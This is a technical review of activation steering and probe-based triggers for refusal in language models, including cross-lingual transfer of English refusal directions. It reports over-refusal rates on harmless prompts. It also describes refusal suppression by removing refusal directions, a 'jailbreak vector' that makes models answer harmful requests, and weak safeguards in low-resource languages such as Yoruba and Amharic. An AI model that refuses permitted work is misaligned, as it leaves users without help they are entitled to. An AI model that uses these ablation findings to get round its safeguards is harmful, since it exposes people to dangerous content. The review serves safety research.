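A trigger can have a high AUROC and still have no good threshold. In Llorente-Saguer (2026), *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, one detector for a small Qwen model has an AUROC of 0.975. With a threshold that limits false alarms to 1%, it catches only 65.4% of harmful prompts, because a minority of harmless prompts score as high as many harmful ones.

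### Harmless requests about harmful subjects

XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words, but most are about harmless subjects, such as how to kill a Python process. Legitimate requests about dangerous subjects, such as a security analyst asking for help studying a piece of malware, are harder to recognise.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested triggers on 450 pairs of such requests. The requests in each pair have the same subject and similar phrasing, but one asks for help with something harmful and the other with legitimate work. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz checked them by hand. The main set has 70 pairs.

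For each of five models, Schwarz computed a harmfulness direction from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, then set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests. Schwarz applied the direction and threshold unchanged to the matched pairs and to a broad test of new AdvBench requests and XSTest's harmless prompts.

In the table, "error" is the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones blocked, so guessing gives 50%. For the last column, Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the others.

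| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmless requests blocked in pairs | Error in pairs, original threshold | Error in pairs, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 98.6% | 49.3% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 81.4% | 43.6% | 22.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 97.1% | 48.6% | 28.6% |
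| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 68.6% | 37.1% | 22.9% |

With the original thresholds, the triggers caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked most of the harmless ones. The same triggers fired on at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. They seem to respond to dangerous subjects, a weakness that differs from responding to alarming words and that XSTest does not expose.

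The last two columns show how much of the error each fault causes. A new threshold removes between a third and a half of it. The rest comes from overlap between harmful and harmless scores, which only a better score could remove.

The scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlap mainly because they vary more by subject than by harm. Within a pair on the same subject, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. But suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 8 for malware, and 6 and 5 for fraud. A threshold of 5.5 would block the legitimate malware request, and one of 8.5 would let the harmful fraud request through.

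Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, cite Schwarz as reporting a larger drop, to an AUROC of 0.590–0.690. Schwarz's paper reports 0.701–0.860 on the main set and a low of about 0.65 across the other three sets. The range Balani and Panda cite may come from an earlier version of Schwarz's paper.

The threshold can also let harmful requests through. Schwarz trained other kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, on the same activations and set their thresholds by the same rule. These classifiers blocked no more than 21.4% of the harmless requests in the pairs, but they caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. So the kind of error depends on how the developer fits the probe as well as on the prompts.

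Triggers of this kind detect more than keywords. Schwarz trained text-only classifiers on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests. They scored AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs, little better than guessing. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), probes reach 0.873 to 0.886 on prompts with labels from outside sources, compared with 0.607 for a text-only classifier. But Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), whom Tsatsos cites, found that word-count classifiers matched their probes for malicious requests and that both failed on new kinds of prompt. How much a probe improves on a text-only classifier seems to vary with the data used to train and test it.

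Training on matched pairs improves the score itself. Probes trained this way on three of the models reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contain information that the direction from AdvBench and Alpaca largely misses. However, text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs also reached about 0.95 on the main set, so the language models that wrote the pairs probably left clues in the wording.

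Results on XSTest also depend on how researchers split the prompts into training and test sets. Balani and Panda, who use English as the baseline for tests in other languages, trained and tested English probes on XSTest and obtained AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.998. Tsatsos obtained at most 0.958, even with probes trained directly on the successor models. Balani and Panda used ordinary cross-validation, which can put prompts of the same type in both sets, while Tsatsos kept all prompts of a type in the same set. The models and token positions also differed, but the split is probably an important reason for the gap.

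### False alarms close to a known failure

Schwarz scored prompts without steering the model. *PatchBench* measures how CAST and unconditional steering change the answers to similar groups of prompts. Half of the harmless prompts in each group share the harmful request's structure, and the other half share its alarming words. Two of the 19 harmful variants are in French and Spanish, but *PatchBench* pools their results with the English ones.

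Refusal rates in percent, harmful prompts / harmless prompts, with CAST's refusal selectivity in the last column:

| Model | No steering | Unconditional steering | CAST | Selectivity with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 1.4 | 95.6 / 33.2 | 82.5 / 17.6 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 0.8 | 89.9 / 36.8 | 67.5 / 8.6 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 2.9 | 88.4 / 52.2 | 81.5 / 29.2 | 52.3 |
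| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 1.2 | 87.1 / 71.6 | 58.5 / 23.2 | 35.3 |

CAST is more selective than unconditional steering on all four models, though by only 2.5 points on Qwen. But its selectivity is well below the 68 to 89 points that Lee and colleagues measured with Sorry-Bench and Alpaca. This test is harder because the harmful requests are ones the model had previously answered, and the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. An automatic classifier identified the refusals and agreed with human judges on 92.6% of a sample. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly reported them, so the true over-refusal rates may be slightly higher.

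These side effects of CAST barely showed up in MMLU scores. Gemma's score, for example, fell by only 0.52 points. The side effects of unconditional steering were easier to detect because it lowered the four models' scores by 6 to 22 points.

When CAST refused harmless prompts on Gemma, the cause was more often alarming words that the prompts shared with harmful ones. On Llama, it was more often shared structure, such as the same question format with a harmless subject. A test that varied only the words would therefore miss much of Llama's over-refusal.

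## Whether an English refusal direction works in other languages

If adding a steering direction computed from English prompts does not make a model refuse in Yoruba, even a perfect trigger will not help. Several teams have tested the intervention without a trigger by steering every prompt.

### Shared representations in the middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an early reason to expect transfer. The researchers converted the activations of Llama 2's intermediate layers into words. When the model translated a French word into Chinese, for example, the middle layers often decoded to the English word, and the Chinese word appeared only in the last layers. Llama 2 is an old model trained mostly on English, so this result could be specific to its training data.

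Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Separating Tongue from Thought* by copying activations from one translation prompt into another. They could change the concept the model expressed without changing the language it wrote in, so the model represents concepts and language at least partly separately.

If the separation were complete, every activation would be a sum of two parts:

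h = meaning + language

In the first section's example, the average activations are (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, and the direction is (3, 4). Suppose another language adds (10, −2) to every activation. The averages become (14, 3) and (11, −1), but their difference is still (3, 4), because the same shift is added to both and cancels. The English direction would work unchanged, though an English threshold would be 4.4 too low.

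The other language might also represent harm more weakly. At half strength, the difference would be (1.5, 2), which is parallel to the English direction but half as long. The cosine similarity would still be 1, even though harmful and harmless prompts would be much harder to tell apart. Parallel directions are therefore evidence that the intervention will transfer, but little evidence that the trigger will.

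Real models share less than this across languages. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that probes learn less similar directions across languages when the languages are low-resource.

### Refusal directions in 14 languages

The main evidence for transfer comes from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) by Wang, Wang and colleagues, who are not the team behind CAM-Steer. They used Google Translate to translate the harmful and harmless prompts from Arditi and colleagues' study into 13 other languages. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, covers seven writing systems and has 572 harmful test prompts per language.

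In the title, a "safety-aligned" language is one in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. Yoruba is the clear exception. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. Gemma-2-9B complied with 56.6% in Yoruba and 0.4% in English.

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while the models answered prompts in each language. Refusals largely disappeared in all the safety-aligned languages. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts had the same effect, so English has no special role. The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel. Their similarity peaked around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and around layers 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B.

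If refusal directions are so similar across languages, something else must explain why refusals are weaker outside English. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, an explanation that concerns what triggers refusal.

### Suppressing refusals and producing them

Removing a direction tests whether a model's existing refusals depend on it. A conditional method for low-resource languages must instead add the direction to produce refusals where the model currently gives few or none, and this may fail even if removing the direction suppresses refusals. The added vector may push the model into a state that never normally occurs in the target language, and the model could then produce garbled text, answer in English or refuse everything.

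The kind of refusal can also vary. Joad and colleagues steered models along each of their 11 refusal directions and had a language model classify the answers. In some refusals the model called the request unethical, in some it treated the request as unclear, and in others it said that a text-based AI cannot act in the physical world. The most common kind depended on the direction. If a direction made a model claim to be confused, a simple count of refusals would include those answers as successes, even though they would give the user a misleading reason.

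Wang and colleagues also added refusal vectors from English, German and Thai to three models. Compliance with harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in most languages. It fell less in Yoruba, where the English vector reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance from about 58% to 28%. All the prompts were harmful, so these figures do not measure over-refusal.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia with about a million native speakers, and Tajik is closely related to Persian. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' Yoruba result for comparison.

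| Language | Model | Compliance with harmful prompts, no steering | With the English vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5-14B | 24.7% | 1% |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5-14B | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5-14B | 92.0% | 43% |
| Yoruba | Gemma-2-9B | 56.6% | 28% |

In Belarusian, the vector turned almost every harmful answer into a refusal. In the other three languages, it did so for about half of them. Even after steering, Bashkir and Tajik were far less protected than Belarusian was before steering. Low resources alone do not predict the outcome, since Belarusian also has little text and few language tools. The model may benefit from Belarusian's similarity to Russian.

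Part of the shortfall may come from the choice of layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was nearly orthogonal to it (cosine about −0.01). The similarity peaked later for Bashkir, at layers 35 to 40, and earlier for Tajik, at layers 20 to 25. Adding a vector at a layer chosen for each language might work better. Translation errors could also have contributed. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones.

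### Directions from languages with few refusals

Transfer from the three new languages to English is weaker. Ivanova also computed a refusal direction from each of these languages and removed each in turn. Removing the Belarusian direction suppressed refusals in English nearly as well as removing the English one. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English prompts and made the model refuse Bashkir prompts more often.

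Raw compliance rates can hide such failures. If a model already complies with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, it will still comply with 92% after someone removes a useless direction, which looks like success. Ivanova therefore divides the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The useless direction then gets a score of zero. This is the score of the Tajik direction on Tajik prompts.

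The figures do not fully support Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to change refusals reliably in any language. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance with harmful Belarusian prompts from 24.7% to 71.9%, a Δ of about 0.63, and also had some effect in English. The two directions are better read as noisy and partly related to refusal.

A refusal direction extracted from a language in which the model hardly ever refuses is likely to be noisy, because the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts reflects little refusal. Developers who want to strengthen refusals in such a language are probably better off with a direction from English or another language in which the model refuses well. Similarly, Kim and Kang (2026) report that a vector that makes models behave maliciously transfers better from high-resource to low-resource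 languages than the other way round.

### Clamping the English direction

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, used English activations to strengthen refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, four languages of Nigeria, and also tested Swahili and Arabic. The direction v is the difference of averages between 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, scaled to length 1. Instead of adding a fixed amount, the method raises the projection onto v to a minimum value α:

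h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v)v

This is called a clamp. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 6. A request with activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, so the clamp adds 4v and moves the activation to (4.4, 4.2), where the projection is 6. A request with activation (4, 5) already has a projection of 6.4, so the clamp doesn't change it.

The clamp resembles a conditional method because it acts only when the refusal signal is weak, but it does so whether or not the prompt is harmful. The signal is weak for a harmful request in Igala that the model is about to answer, and also for almost every harmless request in any language. In the example, the clamp pushes only the harmless request, (2, 1), which the model ought to answer, and not the average harmful one, (4, 5).

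The clamp also gives every activation below α the same projection onto v, which removes any difference along v between the harmful and harmless prompts that produced those activations. If the model still treats these prompts differently, it must be using information in other directions.

Faruna tested four models with about 100 harmful and 50 harmless prompts per language. The outcomes differed greatly between models:

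- On Llama-3-8B, refusals of harmful Igala prompts rose by 81 percentage points, but the model also refused every harmless one.
- On Mistral-7B, they rose by 75 points in Igala, with 6% of harmless prompts refused, and by 25 points in Yoruba, with 8% refused.
- On Llama-3.1-70B, they rose by 96 to 100 points in the four Nigerian languages. Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless prompts.

The third result is the hardest to interpret, although it looks the best. Faruna infers that the 70-billion-parameter model remains useful because steering barely changes its predictions, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. But the divergence was 3.53 for Yoruba and 2.58 for Igala, both above Faruna's limit of 2.5 for acceptable steering. Llama-3-8B refused everything at similar or somewhat higher values, so the larger model may also have refused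 everything.

The gains on the smaller models are upper limits, because many of the responses counted as refusals were statements that the model did not understand the language.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the appendix has enough detail to work out refusal selectivity. These are the results at the strongest setting, α = 70, in percent:

| Language | Harmful prompts refused, no steering | Harmful prompts refused, clamp | Harmless prompts refused, clamp | Selectivity with clamp |
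|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same English vector at the same strength therefore produced fairly selective refusals in Igbo and Igala but nearly indiscriminate ones in Hausa. A weaker setting, α = 50, did not solve the problem in Hausa, where the model refused 45% of the harmful prompts and 34% of the harmless ones. A good trigger would help most in Hausa, by applying the clamp only to the harmful prompts.

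### Problems with the clamp's figures

Several of Faruna's summary claims conflict with the detailed results. The abstract reports that Mistral and Qwen refused fewer than 8% of harmless prompts, but Qwen's rate reached 50% in Hausa. It also reports a loss of accuracy on MMLU below 0.35 percentage points, but Mistral lost 0.98 points. Mistral's accuracy was measured at α = 2 and its refusals at α = 25, so the accuracy loss at α = 25 could be larger.

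Some figures for Llama-3-8B cannot be right as printed, because the unsteered refusal rate and the reported gain add up to more than 100%. In Igbo, the unsteered model refused 30% of harmful prompts, and the clamp reportedly added 80 points. The figures for Hausa, Swahili and Arabic have the same problem. The baselines and the gains may come from different runs.

To fix the over-refusal on Llama-3-8B, Faruna replaced v with the direction of a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. Refusals of harmful prompts then rose by 70 points in Igbo and 62 in Igala, but only 6 in Yoruba. Faruna did not count refusals of harmless prompts for this version, but argues that a KL divergence below 1 rules out a collapse. However, Qwen in Hausa refused half of the harmless prompts with a KL divergence of 0.49. The new version's divergence was also above 1 in Igbo and Igala, so the argument does not apply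 to those languages.

According to the paper, the clamp should work when the unsteered model refuses between 10% and 65% of harmful prompts. Qwen in Igala is an exception, since its refusal rate started at 2% and rose by 49 points.

The results for Arabic are the most puzzling. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 20 points on Llama-3.1-70B, by 10 on Qwen, and by 48 on Llama-3-8B with the autoencoder feature. Faruna concludes that models represent safety in Arabic in a different region of activation space, and warns developers not to use the method in Arabic. But in the appendix, Arabic refusals rose by 21 points on Llama-3-8B with the ordinary direction, although the model also refused 96% of harmless prompts.

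The geometric explanation is doubtful for two other reasons. By Faruna's own measure, Yoruba and Swahili, which both gained refusals, are farther from English (0.95) than Arabic is (0.90). Wang and colleagues also found that the English direction controls refusals in Arabic.

A measurement error may explain this. Faruna reports that unsteered Qwen2.5-7B refuses only 11% of harmful requests in Arabic, while Wang and colleagues report about 84% for the same model. The prompts differ, but a gap that large suggests that Faruna's count missed many Arabic refusals. If so, steering could have changed how the model worded its refusals without making it comply more often. Faruna's repetition penalty of 2.5 may also have contributed. It strongly discourages the model from reusing tokens, which can garble text in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many tokens.

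Faruna's results are therefore weak evidence about how well the clamp works in any one language. But they show that an English vector can change answers in languages with very little training text, and that refusals of harmless prompts need to be checked separately in each language.

*BabelSteering* (Stein, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusal directions computed in English can increase refusals of harmful requests across languages.

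### English and own-language directions compared

English directions work imperfectly in other languages, so a direction from the user's own language might work better. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compares the two for the assistant axis, a direction related to refusal. This axis runs from a model's average activation when playing other characters to its average activation when answering as itself. Steering towards the assistant end makes a model harder to trick with requests to play an unscrupulous character.

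Yoo and colleagues computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, using translations of the same 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, and two Swahili runs 0.886, so random variation explains little of the difference between languages. Similarity to the English axis rose with a language's share of Common Crawl. Chinese was an exception, with plenty of text but a similarity of only 0.62, perhaps because the model's Chinese developer trained it differently in that language.

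The length of the axis rose with resources too, which resembles the half-strength case above.

These differences had surprisingly little effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues combined a role-play jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, including Swahili and Javanese. They scaled the steering to the typical size of activations in each language, so that the comparison depended only on direction. Steering strongly towards the assistant end cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%.

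Steering away from safety increased help with harmful requests, and a language's own axis increased it by an average of 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. The language's own axis also worked slightly better for steering towards safety, but the difference was statistically significant only at the weakest setting, where it was 1.8 points.

So for most purposes the English axis was nearly as good. But the differences could be larger in individual languages than on average. The English and Swahili axes have a cosine of 0.378, so a push along the English axis moves a Swahili activation only 38% as far along the Swahili axis as a push of the same length along the Swahili axis would. The assistant axis is also not a refusal direction, and may transfer differently from one.

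The minimum values used for clamping transferred much worse than the directions. Lu and colleagues (2026), who introduced the assistant axis, had proposed a safeguard that uses the same formula as Faruna's clamp, with a minimum set on English data. Yoo and colleagues found that the model's average activation when answering normally was above this minimum in English and below it in all 30 other languages. The safeguard would therefore tend to act on ordinary answers outside English, and would change activations most in the languages with the least text. Yoo and colleagues measured only the activations, so it is unclear how much this would harm the answers.

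### Transfer in a different kind of model

All the models above write one token at a time. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with an answer made up of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides of each blank. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal in such models also depends largely on one direction.

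In a model trained on English and Chinese, refusal directions transferred strongly between the two languages. A direction from the diffusion model did not transfer reliably to Llama-3-8B, even within English. This suggests that sharing between languages arises within each model, and that no universal refusal vector can be copied between models. Because English and Chinese are both high-resource languages, the result adds little evidence about the languages in which refusals are weakest.

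In the diffusion models, the researchers could also extract a useful direction from template tokens that come before the user's request, because every token can attend to the whole text. In ordinary language models, these tokens contain no information about the request.

### Shared safety neurons

If refusal directions are similar across languages, the parts of the model that produce them may also be shared. Several teams have looked for the few neurons (single units inside a layer) that safe behaviour depends on.

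*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) traces safe behaviour to a sparse set of neurons. It uses this finding to edit a few of the model's weights, without further training, so that the model treats harmful requests in low-resource languages more like those in high-resource ones.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) extends the search from single neurons to connected pathways and reports that high-resource languages share a small set of safety pathways with other languages. The more of these pathways a language shares with the high-resource languages, the safer the model is in that language initially, and the more safety it loses when the researchers disable them. The loss of safety is the more informative finding, because the correlation between shared pathways and initial safety could simply reflect how much text each language has.

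The researchers then translated harmful requests and safe answers into the target language and trained mainly the shared pathways. Unlike adding an English vector, this training is also meant to make requests in the target language activate the existing safety pathways.

English data may be enough if training changes only the parts of the model that languages share. *One Anchor for All* (2026) describes a method for models that process both images and text. It selects neurons that matter for safety across languages and both kinds of input, then uses English examples to update only those neurons. Safety also improved in other languages. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' largest model, by contrast, ordinary English-only training left a clear gap between languages. But the two studies used different models and tests, so the choice of neurons may not explain the difference.

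All three methods change the weights, so like *C-Δθ* they apply to every request without a separate trigger. They are relevant to steering because they suggest that a single, localized mechanism produces refusals in many languages.

Even if an English refusal direction works in another language, harmful requests in that language may not activate it. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions adapted to the local culture. Within each language, the two kinds of prompt had similar activations, but neither was closely connected to the activations that accompany safe behaviour in English. This evidence is correlational. It is compatible with successful steering, since an added vector can supply a refusal signal that the request does not produce.

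## Whether an English-trained trigger recognises harm in other languages

An English refusal direction can work at least partly in other languages, but a conditional method adds it only when the trigger fires. An English-trained trigger can fail in another language for the same two reasons it can fail on unfamiliar English prompts. Its scores may shift, which is easy to fix, or its scores for harmful and harmless prompts may overlap, which is harder to fix.

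In an invented example, a trigger scores three harmful and three harmless prompts in English, and a threshold of 3.5 separates the two groups. Someone then translates the six prompts into two other languages, A and B.

| Language | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| A | 2, 3, 4 | −3, −2, −1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.67 |

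The English threshold catches one of the three harmful prompts in A and none in B. In A, all six scores have fallen by 3, so a new threshold of 0.5 separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In B, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap. A threshold of 0.5 catches all the harmful prompts but also flags two of the three harmless ones, while a threshold of 2.75 flags no harmless prompts but catches only one harmful one.

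If the model's own refusals depend on the same score, it will answer most harmful requests in both languages. Researchers therefore can't use refusal rates to distinguish the two cases and have to look at the scores. They disagree about whether real low-resource languages resemble A or B.

### Poor separation as the cause

Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, and they think that languages with weak refusals are like B. They plotted the activations of harmful and harmless prompts at the layer where they had taken each model's refusal direction. The two groups formed distinct clusters in English but lay closer together in other languages. Harmful prompts that the model answered always lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful prompts that it refused.

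They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance to the prompts in the other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all prompts. It is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 for overlapping clusters.

The table gives the silhouette score, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered.

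| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 / 1.9 | 0.22 / 3.5 | 0.23 / 11.9 | 0.24 / 10.0 | 0.32 / 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 / 9.6 | 0.24 / 13.5 | 0.20 / 14.9 | 0.21 / 21.0 | 0.29 / 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 / 0.4 | 0.29 / 1.4 | 0.28 / 3.1 | 0.28 / 4.5 | 0.23 / 56.6 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, as the explanation predicts. But on Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the weakest refusals. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster is poorly separated from the harmless one. Even if that is right, the score is a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse.

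The silhouette score is also a poor guide to whether a trigger will work, because it measures distance across all directions, while a trigger can work using only one. Suppose the means of two groups of prompts differ by 4 along one direction, and prompts within each group vary with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction and 100 others. A trigger using the first direction would have an AUROC of about 0.998, but the silhouette score would be only about 0.04.

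Wang and colleagues also computed a "jailbreak vector", the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answered minus the average for those it refused. Adding it to refused prompts made the model answer 20% to 70% of them, and subtracting it from answered prompts made the model refuse nearly all of them. A prompt's position along this line therefore affects whether the model refuses it. But the harmful prompts in language A also moved towards the harmless end without overlapping the harmless prompts, so this result fits both explanations.

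Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they examined the stage at which the model produces refusals, and that the model may recognise harm earlier. According to Aziz and colleagues, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) also attribute the weaker refusals to overlap between harmful and harmless prompts, caused by the model's poorer understanding of the language.

### High AUROC where models rarely refuse

Aziz and colleagues think many low-resource languages are more like A. They computed a harmfulness direction from prompts in ten high-resource languages, so their trigger is not strictly English-trained. They then used this direction to score new prompts in 23 languages.

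To choose the layer, they removed the direction at each layer in turn and measured how far refusals fell in the high-resource languages. Refusals fell most at layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two. Removing the direction based on ten languages had a larger effect than removing an English one in Qwen and Gemma, and about the same in Llama.

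At those layers, AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above 0.5. For several combinations of model and language, AUROC was high even though the model refused less than a quarter of the harmful prompts. In all three models, harmful prompts also scored lower on average in the low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent harm in these languages but do not act on it, because the scores are below the range in which the models refuse.

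They tested this by adding the direction to Qwen's activations at increasing strengths. Refusals of harmful prompts recovered in the low-resource languages but peaked at a higher strength than in the high-resource ones, as expected from a downward shift. This result is weaker evidence that Qwen had recognised the harm, because adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and the strength curves cover only harmful ones. The case for recognition therefore depends mainly on the AUROC figures.

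Those figures have two weaknesses. One is that Aziz and colleagues measured activations at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group mainly by whether the model will refuse. The supposed harmfulness direction may therefore partly measure an inclination to refuse. A high AUROC in a language with few refusals could then mean that harmful prompts produce a slight inclination to refuse, too weak to change the answer. Even a slight inclination would be useful to a trigger, which needs only a difference in scores.

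The other weakness is that the harmless prompts were everyday instructions from Alpaca, which are easy to distinguish from requests for malware or weapons by subject alone.

Aziz and colleagues also tested classifiers based on the same high-resource data on harmful prompts from two other benchmarks. Native speakers translated the prompts in MultiJail and wrote or edited those in IndoSafety, which covers Indonesian and related languages. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, was 93.3% on MultiJail and 90.2% on IndoSafety for the best Gemma classifier. Llama's best result on IndoSafety was 71.3%.

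These tests make it less likely that the results depend on machine-translated harmful prompts. But neither benchmark has matching harmless prompts, so Aziz and colleagues reused the Alpaca ones, translated where necessary. The classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, where the requests contain fewer obviously dangerous words. This suggests that the score depends partly on how explicit the wording is.

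### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Balani and Panda tested whether easy harmless prompts explain the high AUROC. They trained probes on English prompts and applied them unchanged to translations in nine languages. The easy test used harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard test took both kinds from XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words. The paper *XSTest* (2023), which introduced that benchmark, attributes many false refusals to models' oversensitivity to such words, so a trigger may plausibly have the same weakness.

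A check on prompt length supports the choice of tests. A classifier that used only the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy prompts and 0.534 on the hard ones, so part of the easy test can be solved without detecting harm.

The table gives the AUROC of the English-trained probes in each language.

| Language | Resource group | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
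|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
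| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On the easy prompts, the probes do well in every language, which agrees with Aziz and colleagues. On the hard ones, Qwen's AUROC falls by an average of 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the medium-resource ones and 0.276 in the low-resource ones. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, shows the same pattern, with average drops of 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251.

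In Swahili, the probe on Qwen ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 79% of the time, so it has some value. In Amharic, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen runs from 0.496 to 0.601, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Amharic on the hard prompts is therefore a real example of language B, where no threshold would help much.

### Translation and tokenization

Poor translations could produce the same pattern. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with NLLB-200, a small open model made for low-resource languages. They then used the same model to translate the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures overlap between short sequences of characters and gives identical texts a score of 100.

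Amharic had the lowest chrF (55.5) and the largest drop in AUROC. Across all nine languages, lower chrF was correlated with larger drops on Qwen (−0.75), but without Amharic the correlation was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all had chrF scores of about 68, yet Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so something other than chrF must explain the difference.

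Balani and Panda also calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly resource group and AUROC drop are related after removing the linear effect of chrF. These were 0.695 for Qwen and 0.709 for Aya. The reported p-values, 0.038 and 0.032, match the formula for ordinary correlations. The formula for partial correlations, which accounts for the extra variable, gives about 0.056 and 0.049, so the evidence is borderline.

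Back-translation may also miss the errors that matter most here. Many XSTest prompts depend on an English word with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process. A translator could choose a verb that applies only to living things, which would make the prompt sound violent or meaningless. Translating that verb back would give "kill" again, so chrF wouldn't detect the error. The high scores in Telugu therefore don't prove that the harmless prompts still sounded harmless.

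Another possible cause is tokenizer fertility, the number of tokens a model uses for a given amount of text. Balani and Panda measured it as tokens per word of the English original. For Qwen, it ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. If the model must assemble each word from many fragments, less information about the meaning might reach the final token.

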